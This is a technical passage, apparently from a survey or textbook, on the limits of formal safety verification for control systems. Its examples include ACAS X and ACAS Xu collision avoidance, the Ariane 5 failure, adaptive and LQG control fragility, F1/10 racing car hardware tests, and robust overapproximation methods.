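Jeannin and colleagues checked version 13 of the table at all 648 billion grid points, which took about eight days on a cluster of 480 processor cores. They counted a point as a counterexample only if the table's advisory failed the condition and another available advisory would have met it. They applied the strict condition only to the roughly 196 billion points where no advisory was yet in force, and found around 15 billion counterexamples. Under the safeable condition, they found between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations. At another 11 to 14 billion points, no advisory met the safeable condition.

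In one of the strict counterexamples, the own aircraft is climbing at 1,980 ft/min. The intruder is 4,000 ft ahead and 600 ft higher, descending at 1,500 ft/min, and the horizontal gap closes at 200 ft/s. If neither aircraft manoeuvres, they pass each other after 20 seconds, about 560 ft apart vertically. The table's advisory is "Do Not Climb". If the pilot promptly levels off, the own aircraft climbs only about 70 ft more, and the intruder passes roughly 30 ft overhead. A later advisory might still prevent a collision, but the first one has created the danger. The ACAS X team had independently found the same behaviour in simulations and was correcting it in a later version.

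In a safeable counterexample, two descending aircraft are 1,500 ft apart horizontally and 300 ft vertically, and they approach each other at only 90 ft/s. The table's advisory is to maintain the descent. The own aircraft is already descending at 2,000 ft/min, and the strongest descent advisory requires 2,500 ft/min, which is too small an increase to get clear. If the pilot takes 5 seconds to follow the first advisory and could follow a second only after 7 seconds, neither a stronger descent nor a reversal works. An initial advisory to climb would have worked.

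These counts are not collision rates, because the grid points are not distributed like real traffic and some counterexamples are harmless, since the conditions are sufficient for safety but not necessary. The proof's model may sometimes be the less realistic of the two. It assumes that the intruder keeps its vertical speed, but a real aircraft that is climbing or descending fast may be more likely to level off. An advisory that relies on this can be sensible even though it fails the test.

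A point that passes is not conclusive either, because the researchers assumed exact knowledge of both aircraft's positions and speeds and did not check the values that the system interpolates between grid points. They call this part of their work a thorough test, not a verification. They also tested a table that the developers were still revising, two years before the ACAS Xa standard appeared.

### An intruder that makes its own decisions

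The assumption that the intruder flies straight is hard to defend in an emergency, when its pilot is also trying to avoid a collision. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, dropped this assumption by turning the hybrid system into a hybrid game, in which two players make the choices. They used an extension of the logic from the car proofs. For a game α, the formula P → [α]Q means that, if P holds at the start, the pilot of the own aircraft has a strategy that guarantees Q whatever the intruder does.

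First the system issues any advisory that passes the safety test, then the own pilot chooses an acceleration, and then the intruder chooses a vertical acceleration, up to a limit c in either direction. In the basic version, the intruder can change its acceleration any number of times, while the own pilot must keep the first one chosen. The model makes this assumption because ACAS X tracks an intruder's position and velocity but not its acceleration.

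In the winning strategy for a climb advisory with minimum acceleration a, the own pilot accelerates at a + c until the climb rate relative to the intruder reaches the target. Even if the intruder accelerates upward at c throughout, the relative acceleration is still a, so the safe region from the earlier work applies unchanged. With a and c both equal to g/4, the pilot has to pull up at g/2. The strategy requires an aircraft that can accelerate at a + c, and no one could prove that an aircraft can always escape a strictly more agile intruder.

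In another model, the intruder controls the horizontal closing speed instead and may set it to anything between zero and a fixed maximum, so the safe region has to work for every speed in that range. The intruder still cannot turn around and chase the other aircraft, and in none of the models can it manoeuvre horizontally and vertically at once. The simplest proof has 163 manual steps and takes 18 seconds to check, while the one for safeable advisories and a vertically manoeuvring intruder has 2,782 steps and takes about 23 minutes.

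The theorems by Cleaveland and colleagues are more general about the intruder but guarantee less about the pilot. In the 2016 theorems, every pilot who meets the advisory's minimum is safe. In the game, a safe way to fly exists, but it can require twice the acceleration that the advisory represents, and the pilot would have to know that. The game models also leave out the reaction delay, which made a large difference in the head-on example. Cleaveland and colleagues did not repeat the comparison with the ACAS X table, so their work does not show how often real advisories fall within the new regions.

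### ACAS Xu and its neural networks

The most studied prototype of ACAS Xu advises pilots to turn rather than climb or descend. Its five possible outputs are "Clear of Conflict" and a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right. Because the lookup table was very large, the developers trained 45 neural networks to approximate it, which reduced its size by a factor of about 1,000. The previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude determine which network is used.

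In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, a program that proves properties of such networks. Each network has 300 units, and each unit either passes its input on or outputs zero. Once it is known which units do which, the network is a linear function and easy to analyse, but there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities, and splits a unit into its two cases only when necessary. One of the properties is that the network must command a turn when an intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the own aircraft. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) reports further proofs with Reluplex, which showed that 177 regions of inputs are safe for these networks. In 125 of them the network always gives the expected advisory, and in the other 52 it never gives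 particular wrong ones.

All these results are about a single run of a network, from one set of inputs to one output. A collision depends on a long series of runs, because each turn changes the positions from which the next advisory follows. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed this closed loop. They chose conditions that favour the system:

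- The intruder flies straight at constant speed.
- The own aircraft keeps its speed and follows each advisory immediately and exactly.
- The sensors make no errors.

They worked backwards from near collisions. They divided all situations with the aircraft less than 500 ft apart at the same altitude into 1,267,200 small sets, by position, speeds, heading, previous advisory and whether the aircraft had been flying at the same altitude all along. For each set, they calculated exactly where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, given the turn in progress. They then ran the networks on those earlier situations, kept only the ones that would have produced that turn, and went back another second. If no earlier situations eventually remain, no encounter can end in that set. If a path backwards reaches a distance of more than 60,760 ft (10 nautical miles), where the system is not yet active,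 it describes an encounter that begins normally and ends in a near collision.

To keep the number of network runs finite, Bak and Tran rounded the positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks. A path to a near collision found this way applies only to the rounded system, so they reran the encounter from the same starting point with the original networks and no rounding. The search usually took less than a minute to find an encounter that also ended in a near collision in the original system.

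In the most troubling example, a fast intruder approaches a slow aircraft from behind. The own aircraft flies at 114 ft/s (68 knots) and the intruder at 1,100 ft/s (652 knots). They start about 61,500 ft apart at the same altitude, and on their original courses they would miss each other by roughly 4,300 ft. After seven seconds the system commands a weak right turn. It keeps the aircraft turning right, more strongly towards the end, until the two are 253 ft apart about a minute after the start. In another example, the command changes from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near collision. At that moment the intruder passes directly behind the own aircraft, and the angle to the intruder jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Bak and Tran suspect that this jump in the input caused the failure.

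The Reluplex proofs remain correct, because none of them excludes such an encounter. A network can command a turn whenever an intruder is straight ahead, as the property requires, and still turn the aircraft into the path of an intruder coming from behind. Even in a head-on encounter, the property doesn't require the turn to come early enough to avoid a collision, or the next advisory to continue it. Proving that flight is safe, and not only that single outputs are correct, requires the equations of motion, which Reluplex's checks don't include.

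The favourable conditions would weaken a safety proof, but they strengthen a counterexample because bad sensors or a slow response cannot have caused the failures. It is less clear how much the result matters in practice. The speeds lie within the range the networks were trained for, but many of the failures combine a very slow own aircraft with a very fast intruder. When Bak and Tran simulated encounters chosen at random from the whole range, all at a single altitude, about 17 in 1.5 million ended in a near collision. They also point out that developers often judge such systems by whether they reduce the total number of near collisions in simulation. A system can reduce the total and still cause some near collisions that would not otherwise have happened. Their result concerns an early prototype and does not apply to the system that RTCA standardised in 2020.

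Safety proofs for the closed loop cover narrower conditions. Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe when the own aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s. The proof took about 32 minutes. At 964 ft/s, just below that range, the original system has a near collision. The proof applies to the original networks only if the manufacturer builds the rounding into the product, which Bak and Tran recommend as a route to certification. The proof also checks the distance between the aircraft only once per second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at a combined 2,200 ft/s cross the 1,000 ft-wide danger zone in less than half a second, so they could pass through it between checks. Bak and Tran note that standard methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

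*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) reports an analysis that works forwards from the start of the encounter. For the scenario it covers, the analysis took about 12 days and proved ACAS Xu safe from 90.3% of the possible initial states. It did not determine whether the system is safe from the remaining 9.7%.

### Two accidents

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Their TCAS units had issued compatible advisories, telling the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. An air traffic controller, unaware of these advisories, had told the Tupolev's crew to descend. They followed the controller's instruction, so both aircraft descended.

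This decision breaks the assumption about how the Tupolev's pilot responds. No theorem about ACAS X covers an aircraft that accelerates away from its advisory for the rest of the encounter, however long a reaction delay the model allows. For the Boeing, whose crew complied, the decision breaks the assumption that the intruder keeps a constant vertical speed. The hybrid game allows for an intruder that starts to descend, but only if the own aircraft can descend faster and its pilot knows that the standard response is no longer enough. A later version of TCAS, 7.1, improved the logic for reversing an advisory when the other aircraft moves the wrong way.

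On 29 January 2025, an American regional jet on approach to Reagan National Airport in Washington collided with an Army helicopter at about 300 ft, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. About 20 seconds before impact, the jet's TCAS gave a traffic alert, which draws the crew's attention to another aircraft. It gave no resolution advisory, because TCAS suppresses these below roughly 1,000 ft above the ground, where an instruction to descend could be fatal and nearby traffic would set off many needless alerts.

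Here the crew received no advisory. In the delayed-response model of Jeannin and colleagues, the system may wait to issue an advisory only if one issued after the wait would still be safe. A system that issues no advisories below a fixed height, wherever the other aircraft is, does not meet this condition. The model also omits the ground, so it cannot represent the reason for withholding advisories. A proof for low altitude would need a model of terrain, a limit on descents and a rule for when the system may withhold advisories. It might show that no advisory is safe in many encounters close to the runway, in which case routes and controllers would have to keep the aircraft apart.

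## Why can a verified controller fail on the real machine?

At Überlingen, a crew acted differently from the pilots in the model. The technical parts of a control loop can also behave differently from their models, and the consequences are easy to calculate for the braking car. In the model, the car brakes at 8 m/s² and needs 25 m to stop from 20 m/s.

| Kind of mismatch | Example | Consequence |
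|---|---|---|
| Wrong parameter | The road allows only 5 m/s² of braking | The car needs 40 m to stop |
| Neglected dynamics | The brake force builds up gradually, with a time constant of 0.2 s | It needs about 29 m |
| Disturbance | On a 5% downhill slope, gravity takes 0.5 m/s² off the braking | It needs almost 27 m |
| Sensing | The sensor shows the obstacle 2 m too far away | The car brakes 2 m late and hits it at 5.7 m/s |
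| Timing | The car only just passes the acceleration test, and the next decision comes after 0.3 s instead of 0.1 s | It hits the obstacle at 9 m/s |
| Use outside the intended range | The sensor's 60 m range is enough for speeds up to 30 m/s, but someone drives at 35 m/s | The car needs 77 m to stop |

The boundaries between parameter errors, neglected dynamics and outside disturbances are not sharp, and *Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025) combines all three in a single unknown term in the equations of motion. Distinguishing them is still useful because engineers can correct a wrong parameter by changing a number, but no single value of b describes brakes that build up force gradually. To give the right stopping distance for the brakes in the table, b would have to be 6.9 m/s² from 20 m/s and 6.2 m/s² from 10 m/s.

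### The braking car on a slippery road

The barrier certificate for the car was B = v²/(2b) − d, the distance needed to stop minus the distance available. If the certificate has b = 8 and the road gives 5 m/s², the derivative during braking is

B′ = (v/8)(−5) + v = 0.375v

instead of zero, so B rises by 0.375 for every metre the car travels. A car that starts to brake 25 m from the obstacle begins with B = 0 and arrives with B ≈ 9.4, which corresponds to a speed of about 12 m/s. The proof is still valid, but it derives B′ = 0 from the equation v′ = −8, and on this road v′ = −5.

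A smaller error can be harmless. If the road allows braking at 7.9 m/s² instead of 8, the car needs 25.3 m to stop, so a car that starts braking with 26 m left still stops in time. Some controllers tolerate small errors less well.

### An optimal controller without a margin

For a linear plant with random noise, engineers can use linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control to calculate the controller that minimises an average penalty, typically a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared control effort. The controller has two parts. A Kalman filter estimates the plant's state from noisy measurements and uses the model to predict the effect of each command. A regulator then multiplies the estimates by fixed gains to produce the next command. Under standard conditions, the loop is provably stable if the plant matches the model exactly.

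The stability margin is the amount by which the plant can differ from the model before deviations start to grow instead of dying out. When the controller can measure the whole state and needs no filter, the margin is large. The loop remains stable even if the actuator has as little as half its modelled strength or is far stronger than modelled. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) shows that no stability margin is guaranteed once the filter is included.

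Doyle's counterexample has two state variables:

x₁′ = x₁ + x₂ + w
x₂′ = x₂ + mu + w

Here u is the command, w is random noise, and m is the actuator's true strength relative to the model, which assumes m = 1. The controller can measure only x₁, with some noise. Its design depends on the weight q that the cost gives to deviations and on the strength σ of the noise w. The optimal regulator gain is F = 2 + √(4 + q), and the optimal filter gain is K = 2 + √(4 + σ). The loop can be stable only if

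1 − (F + K − 4)/(2FK) < m < 1 + 1/(FK)

With q = σ = 1, an actuator 6% stronger than modelled makes the loop unstable. With q = σ = 10,000, a 0.01% difference is enough, and increasing q and σ further shrinks the tolerance toward zero. Roughly speaking, the filter mispredicts the effect of every command, and the high gains feed these errors back into the plant.

Engineers had often reduced the penalty on control effort or assumed more noise to try to make a design less sensitive to errors. In this example, both changes make the design more fragile. Doyle added that the problem can also occur with plants that are stable on their own. He concluded that designers must test the margins of each design, though the counterexample doesn't show that LQG controllers are usually fragile.

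### Adaptive controllers and fast dynamics

Adaptive control is meant to compensate for wrong parameters. An adaptive controller changes its own gains during operation until the plant behaves like a chosen reference model. By about 1980, researchers had proved that several such designs keep the whole system stable even if the plant's parameters are unknown, but the proofs assumed that the designer knew certain facts about the form of the plant's equations.

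Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues challenged these results in *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1982). The journal version, *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1985), uses this plant:

2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229)

This is a transfer function, which describes how the plant responds to inputs of different frequencies. Its poles, the values of s at which a denominator is zero, determine how quickly the plant's own motions die out. The designer's model is the left factor, which represents y′ = −y + 2u and has a pole at −1. The model omits the right factor, which has poles at −15 ± 2i, so its motions die out fifteen times as fast as the modelled one. The right factor equals 1 for a constant input, so a slow test would not reveal it.

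The controller computes u = k_y·y + k_r·r, where r is the command that the output y should follow. The reference model is y′ = −3y + 3r. According to the designer's model, the gains k_y = −1 and k_r = 1.5 match the reference model exactly. The controller is not given these values. To find them, it changes each gain at a rate proportional to the current error times the signal that the gain multiplies.

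In the designer's model, a more negative k_y only makes the loop settle faster. For the full plant with fixed gains, stability depends on the polynomial

s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229 − 458k_y

and a standard test shows that the loop becomes unstable when k_y falls below about −17. At that point it oscillates at √259 ≈ 16.1 radians per second, or about 2.6 cycles per second. At this frequency the plant's output lags half a cycle behind its input, so feedback meant to oppose a deviation reinforces it. The output of the simplified model never lags by more than a quarter of a cycle, and the stability proofs rely on this.

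Rohrs and colleagues simulated the adaptive controller with the full plant:

| Command r | Disturbance added to the output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | None | Unstable |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | None | No instability observed |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | Unstable |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | Unstable after a long drift of the gains |
| 0 | Constant 3 | Unstable after a long drift of the gains |

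The cases with drift are the most worrying, because the output seems to have settled while k_y continues to change. With a constant command, the output matches the reference model whenever k_r = ½ − k_y. The correct gains satisfy this equation, but so do k_y = −20 and k_r = 20.5, which make the real loop unstable. A persistent disturbance prevents the error from reaching zero, so the controller keeps adjusting its gains until they leave the stable range. The time this takes is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains in the output, so halving that disturbance makes the drift last four times as long but doesn't prevent the instability.

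In a commentary printed with the paper, the control theorist Karl Johan Åström gave a different explanation. A constant command contains only enough information to determine one gain, so two gains can drift along a curve. A sufficiently strong and slow sinusoidal command would determine both, and the neglected dynamics would then cause no trouble. If engineers cannot choose the command, the controller can add test signals or stop adapting when the data are uninformative. Åström called this the common-sense rule "don't fit a model to bad data". Rohrs and colleagues accepted that informative commands help, but warned that such a system may still tolerate only extremely small modelling errors or disturbances.

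They also softened their conclusion. In a 1983 version of the paper, they wrote that the existing algorithms "cannot be considered as serious practical alternatives" to other methods. In 1985, they accepted the algorithms when a stable backup controller or another safety net is available.

Later researchers changed both the algorithms and the assumptions. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues prove robustness to unmodelled dynamics for linear plants. Their result no longer needs an exact description of the fast dynamics, but the controller must be able to measure the plant's states.

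### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up less than 40 seconds into its flight. The Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to software reused from Ariane 4 in the inertial reference system, which calculates the rocket's orientation and velocity. The software converted a value related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. On this flight the value was too large, and the system's computer shut down.

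Engineers had analysed every operation that might fail and found seven variables at risk of overflowing. They protected only four of them, to keep the computer's workload below 80%. They reasoned that the other three were physically limited or had a large safety margin.

This was true of the horizontal value on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 builds up horizontal velocity five times as fast. The Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check the unprotected variables. The project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification. The calculation was useful only before lift-off. It continued for about 40 seconds of flight because of a requirement from Ariane 4, where it allowed a quick restart after an interrupted countdown.

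The rocket carried an identical backup unit, which protects against random hardware faults. But both units ran the same software on the same trajectory, and the backup had failed a fraction of a second earlier. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and aerodynamic forces broke up the rocket.

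Testing could have revealed the error, but in 1992 the project decided to simulate complete flights with software stand-ins for the inertial units. After the accident, investigators ran the real software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure.

A formal proof might not have prevented the loss. To prove that the conversion never overflows, someone would have had to state a range for the horizontal velocity, and a reviewer might have noticed that the range came from Ariane 4. If nobody had noticed, the proof would have succeeded and the rocket would still have failed. The Board recommended identifying every implicit assumption in the flight software and including trajectory data in specifications and test requirements. The European Space Agency's summary of the report, *Ariane 501* (1996), promised action on all the recommendations, including tests of the unit's electronics with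 simulated real trajectories.

### A racing car in a hallway

Researchers rarely try to verify several controllers for the same task and then run all of them on a real machine, including the ones they could not verify. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) did this in *Case Study* with the F1/10, a one-tenth-scale model racing car. The car drives at up to about 2.4 m/s through a hallway with right-angled turns and senses the walls with a LiDAR, which measures distances with laser rays. Ten times per second, a neural network uses 21 of these distances to choose a steering angle of up to 15 degrees to either side.

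One part of the model describes the car's motion, with constants that the researchers fitted to the real car. The other uses geometry to calculate the distance from the car to the wall along each ray. Ivanov and colleagues trained twelve networks on this model with two learning algorithms, DDPG and TD3. They then tried to prove that a car starting anywhere in a strip 20 cm wide stays at least 0.3 m from the walls for seven seconds, long enough to take the first turn. Their tool, Verisig, converts the network into a hybrid system and passes the closed loop to Flow*.

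Verisig verified seven of the twelve controllers. For four others, the researchers stopped the calculation after 10 hours on the smallest pieces of the starting strip, and the software crashed on the last one. They then drove the real car ten times with each controller in a hallway of the same dimensions, first with most reflective surfaces covered and then with the hallway unmodified. A run counted as safe if the car did not hit a wall.

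| Controller (algorithm, neurons per layer, number) | Verification | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, hallway unmodified |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64, no. 1 | Verified | 9/10 | 0/10 |
| DDPG, 64, no. 2 | Verified | 9/10 | 2/10 |
| DDPG, 64, no. 3 | Unfinished | 10/10 | 8/10 |
| DDPG, 128, no. 1 | Unfinished | 10/10 | 8/10 |
| DDPG, 128, no. 2 | Unfinished | 7/10 | 4/10 |
| DDPG, 128, no. 3 | Unfinished | 9/10 | 0/10 |
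| TD3, 64, no. 1 | Verified | 8/10 | 9/10 |
| TD3, 64, no. 2 | Verified | 10/10 | 9/10 |
| TD3, 64, no. 3 | Verified | 10/10 | 9/10 |
| TD3, 128, no. 1 | Verified | 9/10 | 9/10 |
| TD3, 128, no. 2 | Verified | 9/10 | 9/10 |
| TD3, 128, no. 3 | Software crash | 9/10 | 9/10 |
| All | | 109/120 | 76/120 |

The LiDAR was the main cause of the crashes. When a ray hits a reflective surface, it can bounce away, and the sensor then reports open space where there is a wall. The geometric model doesn't include this fault. Covering the surfaces made the fault rarer but did not eliminate it.

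Ten runs per controller are too few to reveal small differences between controllers. If a controller succeeds in nine runs out of ten, the usual 95% confidence interval for its true success rate extends from about 56% to almost 100%. The difference between 0 and 8 safe runs is too large to plausibly be chance, but differences among 8, 9 and 10 could easily be. All the runs took place with one car in one hallway, so they are weak evidence about hallways with other surfaces.

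In tests by Ivanov and colleagues, the cars were usually safe when the surroundings resembled the model. With the surfaces covered, the verified controllers were safe in 64 of 70 runs (91%), and the five unverified controllers were safe in 45 of 50 (90%). The verified controllers therefore crashed about as often as the others, which does not support the paper's conclusion that verification is "strongly correlated with safe performance" in such surroundings. The similar crash rates are not very surprising, because a controller that the tool failed to verify may still be safe in the model.

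In the unmodified hallway, the learning algorithm used to train a controller was a much better predictor of safety than whether the controller had been verified. The TD3 controllers were safe in 54 of 60 runs and the DDPG controllers in 22 of 60. Among the DDPG controllers, the two verified ones were safe in 2 of 20 runs and the four unverified ones in 20 of 40.

How hard a controller is to verify may be a better guide to its behavior on the real machine than whether it was verified. Verisig divides the starting strip into slices and uses thinner ones when the calculation becomes too imprecise. The verified TD3 controllers needed slices 0.5 cm wide, while the two verified DDPG controllers needed 0.2 cm slices. Ivanov and colleagues take the need for thin slices as a sign that a network may react strongly to small changes in its input, and both DDPG controllers did badly in the unmodified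 hallway. Slice width is not a reliable guide, though, because two controllers that Verisig could not verify even with 0.1 cm slices were safe in 8 of 10 runs.

The researchers reproduced the crashes in simulation by removing five rays near the corner. With those rays missing, the first DDPG controller was safe in 24% of simulated runs, and the first TD3 controller with 128 neurons per layer was safe in 83%. They also tried and failed to train a controller that could cope with the missing rays.

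### Adding the sensor faults to the model

Four years later, Waite, Robey and colleagues used recordings from the unmodified hallway to improve the model (*Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, 2023). They trained a neural network to predict, from the car's position and heading, which rays the sensor would lose. In the new model, a lost ray returns the maximum distance, as on the real car. The version they used for verification predicted every ray correctly in 87% of scans.

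They then simulated all twelve controllers with this model. The first DDPG controller was safe in 16% of simulated runs and in none of its ten real runs. Five of the six TD3 controllers were safe in 92% to 98% of simulated runs, and each was safe in nine of ten real runs. The simulation was far off for the second DDPG controller with 128 neurons per layer, which was safe in 88% of simulated runs but only 40% of real ones.

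Even the good matches are weak evidence, because Waite and colleagues had only 115 recorded runs and used all of them for training. The recordings also didn't include the car's true position, so the researchers estimated it using the original models of the car and the LiDAR. Errors in those models could therefore affect the new one.

To make the car safer, Waite and colleagues added a second network meant to restore the lost rays before the scan reaches the controller. They proved that one TD3 controller with this addition gets through the turn safely in the new model, so the proof covers a fault that had caused real crashes. However, this controller had already completed 9 of 10 runs in the unmodified hallway without the addition, and they left tests on the real car to future work. They also describe all twelve original controllers as verified, although the 2019 results list only seven.

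### Hardware tests from 2025 and 2026

In more recent experiments, safety has sometimes carried over to the real machine better than performance. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) reports 500 real trials with a Clearpath Jackal, a small wheeled robot, in a laboratory laid out like the simulation. The success rate fell from 98.3% in simulation to 90.0% in reality, which the researchers attribute to real-world difficulties such as sensor noise and actuator delays. The safety rate barely changed, from 99.1% to 99.2%. The controller had learned to keep a cautious distance from obstacles, so a moderate error could delay the robot without causing a collision.

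*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) describes a similar result with a Stretch 2, an indoor robot. A separate safety module can override the controller that carries out the task. The researchers could certify 77.1% of the possible inputs as safe in advance, and on the real robot the module intervened in 7.8% of steps. The robot completed fewer tasks than in simulation, but the researchers report that the safety mechanism remained fully effective, which they say requires properly calibrated safety sensors. A similar assumption about the sensor failed in the racing car's hallway.

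Mao and colleagues tested an earlier method, developed in part by two of them, that has a theoretical safety guarantee. They used it to train a controller for a four-legged robot in simulation, varying the friction and delays to prepare it for real conditions. On the real robot, the controller did not keep the body's height and speed within the safe limits. It had trained at 0.6 m/s but was tested at a commanded speed of 0.35 m/s, so the failure may be partly due to use outside its intended range. The guarantee of their new method assumes that the mismatch between model and reality stays within a bound, and they acknowledge that this may not hold in unpredictable surroundings.

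Two controllers verified for the same task can also behave differently on the real machine. In *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (2026), the task was to balance a pole on a moving cart. One verified controller, which added learned corrections to a conventional controller, kept oscillating on the real cart. Small verified networks trained without the conventional controller worked better. The researchers conclude that the combined design is more sensitive to the sim-to-real gap (the difference between performance in simulation and on the real machine) because its conventional part depends on an inaccurate model.

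*Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) suggests a way to compare controllers before running them on hardware. The method uses repeated simulation to determine how large a set of operating conditions each controller can handle, with statistical confidence instead of a proof. The paper reports that the size of this set indicates the controller's quality. Like the slice widths for the racing car, this measure could help engineers choose between controllers that all pass the same yes-or-no test. Because it comes from a simulator, it can miss a problem that the simulator leaves out, such as a wall that reflects the laser.

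## How much modelling error can a proof be made to absorb?

The braking car crashed on the slippery road because its model allowed only one deceleration. A model can allow a whole range instead. Let F(x, u) be the set of states that the model permits one step after state x under command u. The model is a sound overapproximation of the machine if, for every state and command in the intended range of operation,

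x⁺ ∈ F(x, u)

where x⁺ is the state the machine actually reaches. F may be inexact in every other respect. It may permit motions that never happen, and it need not give their probabilities.

A safety proof about F is an induction, like the earlier invariant proofs. Let J be a set that contains every starting state and no unsafe state. Suppose that F(x, u) lies inside J whenever x is in J and u is the controller's command. The machine starts in J, and whenever it is in J, its next state lies in F(x, u) and so also in J. It therefore never reaches an unsafe state. The proof assumes nothing about how the machine moves except that its next state lies in F(x, u), so it also covers a machine whose equations nobody knows or whose behaviour changes from one step to the next.

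### A range of decelerations

Suppose the car's model allows any deceleration from 5 to 9 m/s². The barrier certificate then has to use the weakest braking, which gives B = v²/10 − d. If the real deceleration is a, the derivative is

B′ = (v/5)(−a) + v = v(1 − a/5)

This is never positive as long as a is at least 5, even if a changes during the stop as the car crosses wet patches. However, at 20 m/s the car has to start braking 40 m before the obstacle instead of 25 m. This proof doesn't use the upper limit of 9, though that limit would matter for a claim about the car behind.

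Ice that allows only 1.5 m/s² is still outside the range. There B rises by 0.7 for every metre travelled, and a car that brakes from 20 m/s with 40 m left hits the obstacle at almost 17 m/s. The modeller can extend the range down to 1.5, but the car then needs 133 m to stop. If its sensor sees 60 m ahead, the wider range also limits how fast the car may drive:

| Weakest braking in the model | Distance needed from 20 m/s | Highest speed with a 60 m sensor range |
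|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 25 m | 31 m/s (112 km/h) |
| 5 m/s² | 40 m | 24 m/s (88 km/h) |
| 1.5 m/s² | 133 m | 13 m/s (48 km/h) |

A car that obeys the last row is safe on ice, but it also drives at 48 km/h on a dry motorway in July. If the model allowed the brakes to fail completely, only a parked car could be proved safe. The modeller therefore has to exclude some conditions, and it remains an assumption that they won't occur. Some conditions are also hard to put into a set. Mao and colleagues give the example of freezing rain, which is hard to simulate or predict and for which historical data are often too scarce.

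### Bounded disturbances and the small-gain condition

The same range can be written as a deceleration of 7 m/s² plus an unknown disturbance of at most 2 m/s² in either direction. For a general model x′ = f(x) + w, where the disturbance w is never larger than w̄, the third barrier condition becomes

∇B(x) · f(x) + ‖∇B(x)‖ w̄ ≤ 0

The added term is the fastest rise in B that any permitted disturbance can cause. In the car example, the disturbance affects only the speed. Braking at 7 m/s² makes B fall at a rate of 0.4v, and the worst disturbance makes it rise at the same rate, so the net rate of change is zero.

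This set covers slopes and wet patches but not brakes that build up their force gradually, because their deceleration starts at zero. Robust control, the branch of control theory that designs for uncertain plants, has a test for such neglected dynamics. It treats the error as a separate unknown system connected to the loop. The gain of a system is the largest factor by which it can amplify a signal. If the known loop has gain g₁ and the unknown part has gain g₂, a disturbance that travels once around both comes back multiplied by at most g₁g₂. The small-gain condition is

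g₁g₂ < 1

Each round trip then shrinks the disturbance, and the total stays finite. If both parts are stable on their own, so is the combination.

Suppose a cruise controller corrects speed errors by commanding an acceleration of −k(v − r), where v is the car's speed and r is the set speed, but the actuator responds τ seconds late. At frequency ω, the delayed response differs from an immediate one by at most ωτ times the command. Feedback multiplies this error by k/√(ω² + k²) as it returns to the command. The product of these two factors is always less than kτ, so the loop is stable if kτ ≤ 1. With a delay of 0.2 s, this condition allows k up to 5 per second.

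An exact calculation for a pure delay would allow k up to about 7.9. The small-gain limit is lower because it covers every stable actuator error of the same size or smaller, including a force that builds up with a time constant of 0.2 s. The neglected dynamics in Rohrs's example are an error of this type, but the test assumes fixed gains, and the controller in that example kept changing its gains. Samari and colleagues describe a similar use of small-gain reasoning for large networks such as power grids, where engineers certify each subsystem separately and then combine the certificates.

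### Fitting the set to a real machine

All of these proofs need a bound on the error, and that bound has to come from the real machine. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) calls a model reachset-conformant if, at every time step, the outputs it allows include every output the real system can produce. This condition is necessary and sufficient for safety properties to transfer from the model to the real system. If a real car could reach one position outside the model's set, a specification that forbids only that position would hold in the model and fail on the road. As with other assumptions about a real machine, measurements can refute conformance but not prove it.

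For some properties, even this is too weak. A pendulum might stay on whichever side someone pushes it to, while in the model it always swings across to the other side. At each moment, both can be on the left or on the right, so the sets match. A proof that the pendulum always changes sides would still hold for the model, although the real pendulum never does.

Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, show that the difference between matching a system moment by moment and matching its whole trajectories matters in practice. They fitted models to 200 runs of a simulated pendulum and tested them on new runs. The reachset-conformant models contained about 99% of the new runs when checked moment by moment, but could not reproduce any of them as a continuous motion. Models fitted to whole trajectories reproduced about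 98% of them, with sets of nearly the same size.

Engineers can also keep the model unchanged and weaken the claim. *Formal property verification in a conformance testing framework* (Abbas, Mittelmann and Fainekos, 2014) measures how far the outputs of two models differ, then rewrites a property proved for one so that it holds for the other. Suppose that in a simple model the car always stops at least 1 m short of the obstacle, and that its position in a detailed model never differs by more than 0.4 m. In the detailed model, the car then stops at least 0.6 m short.

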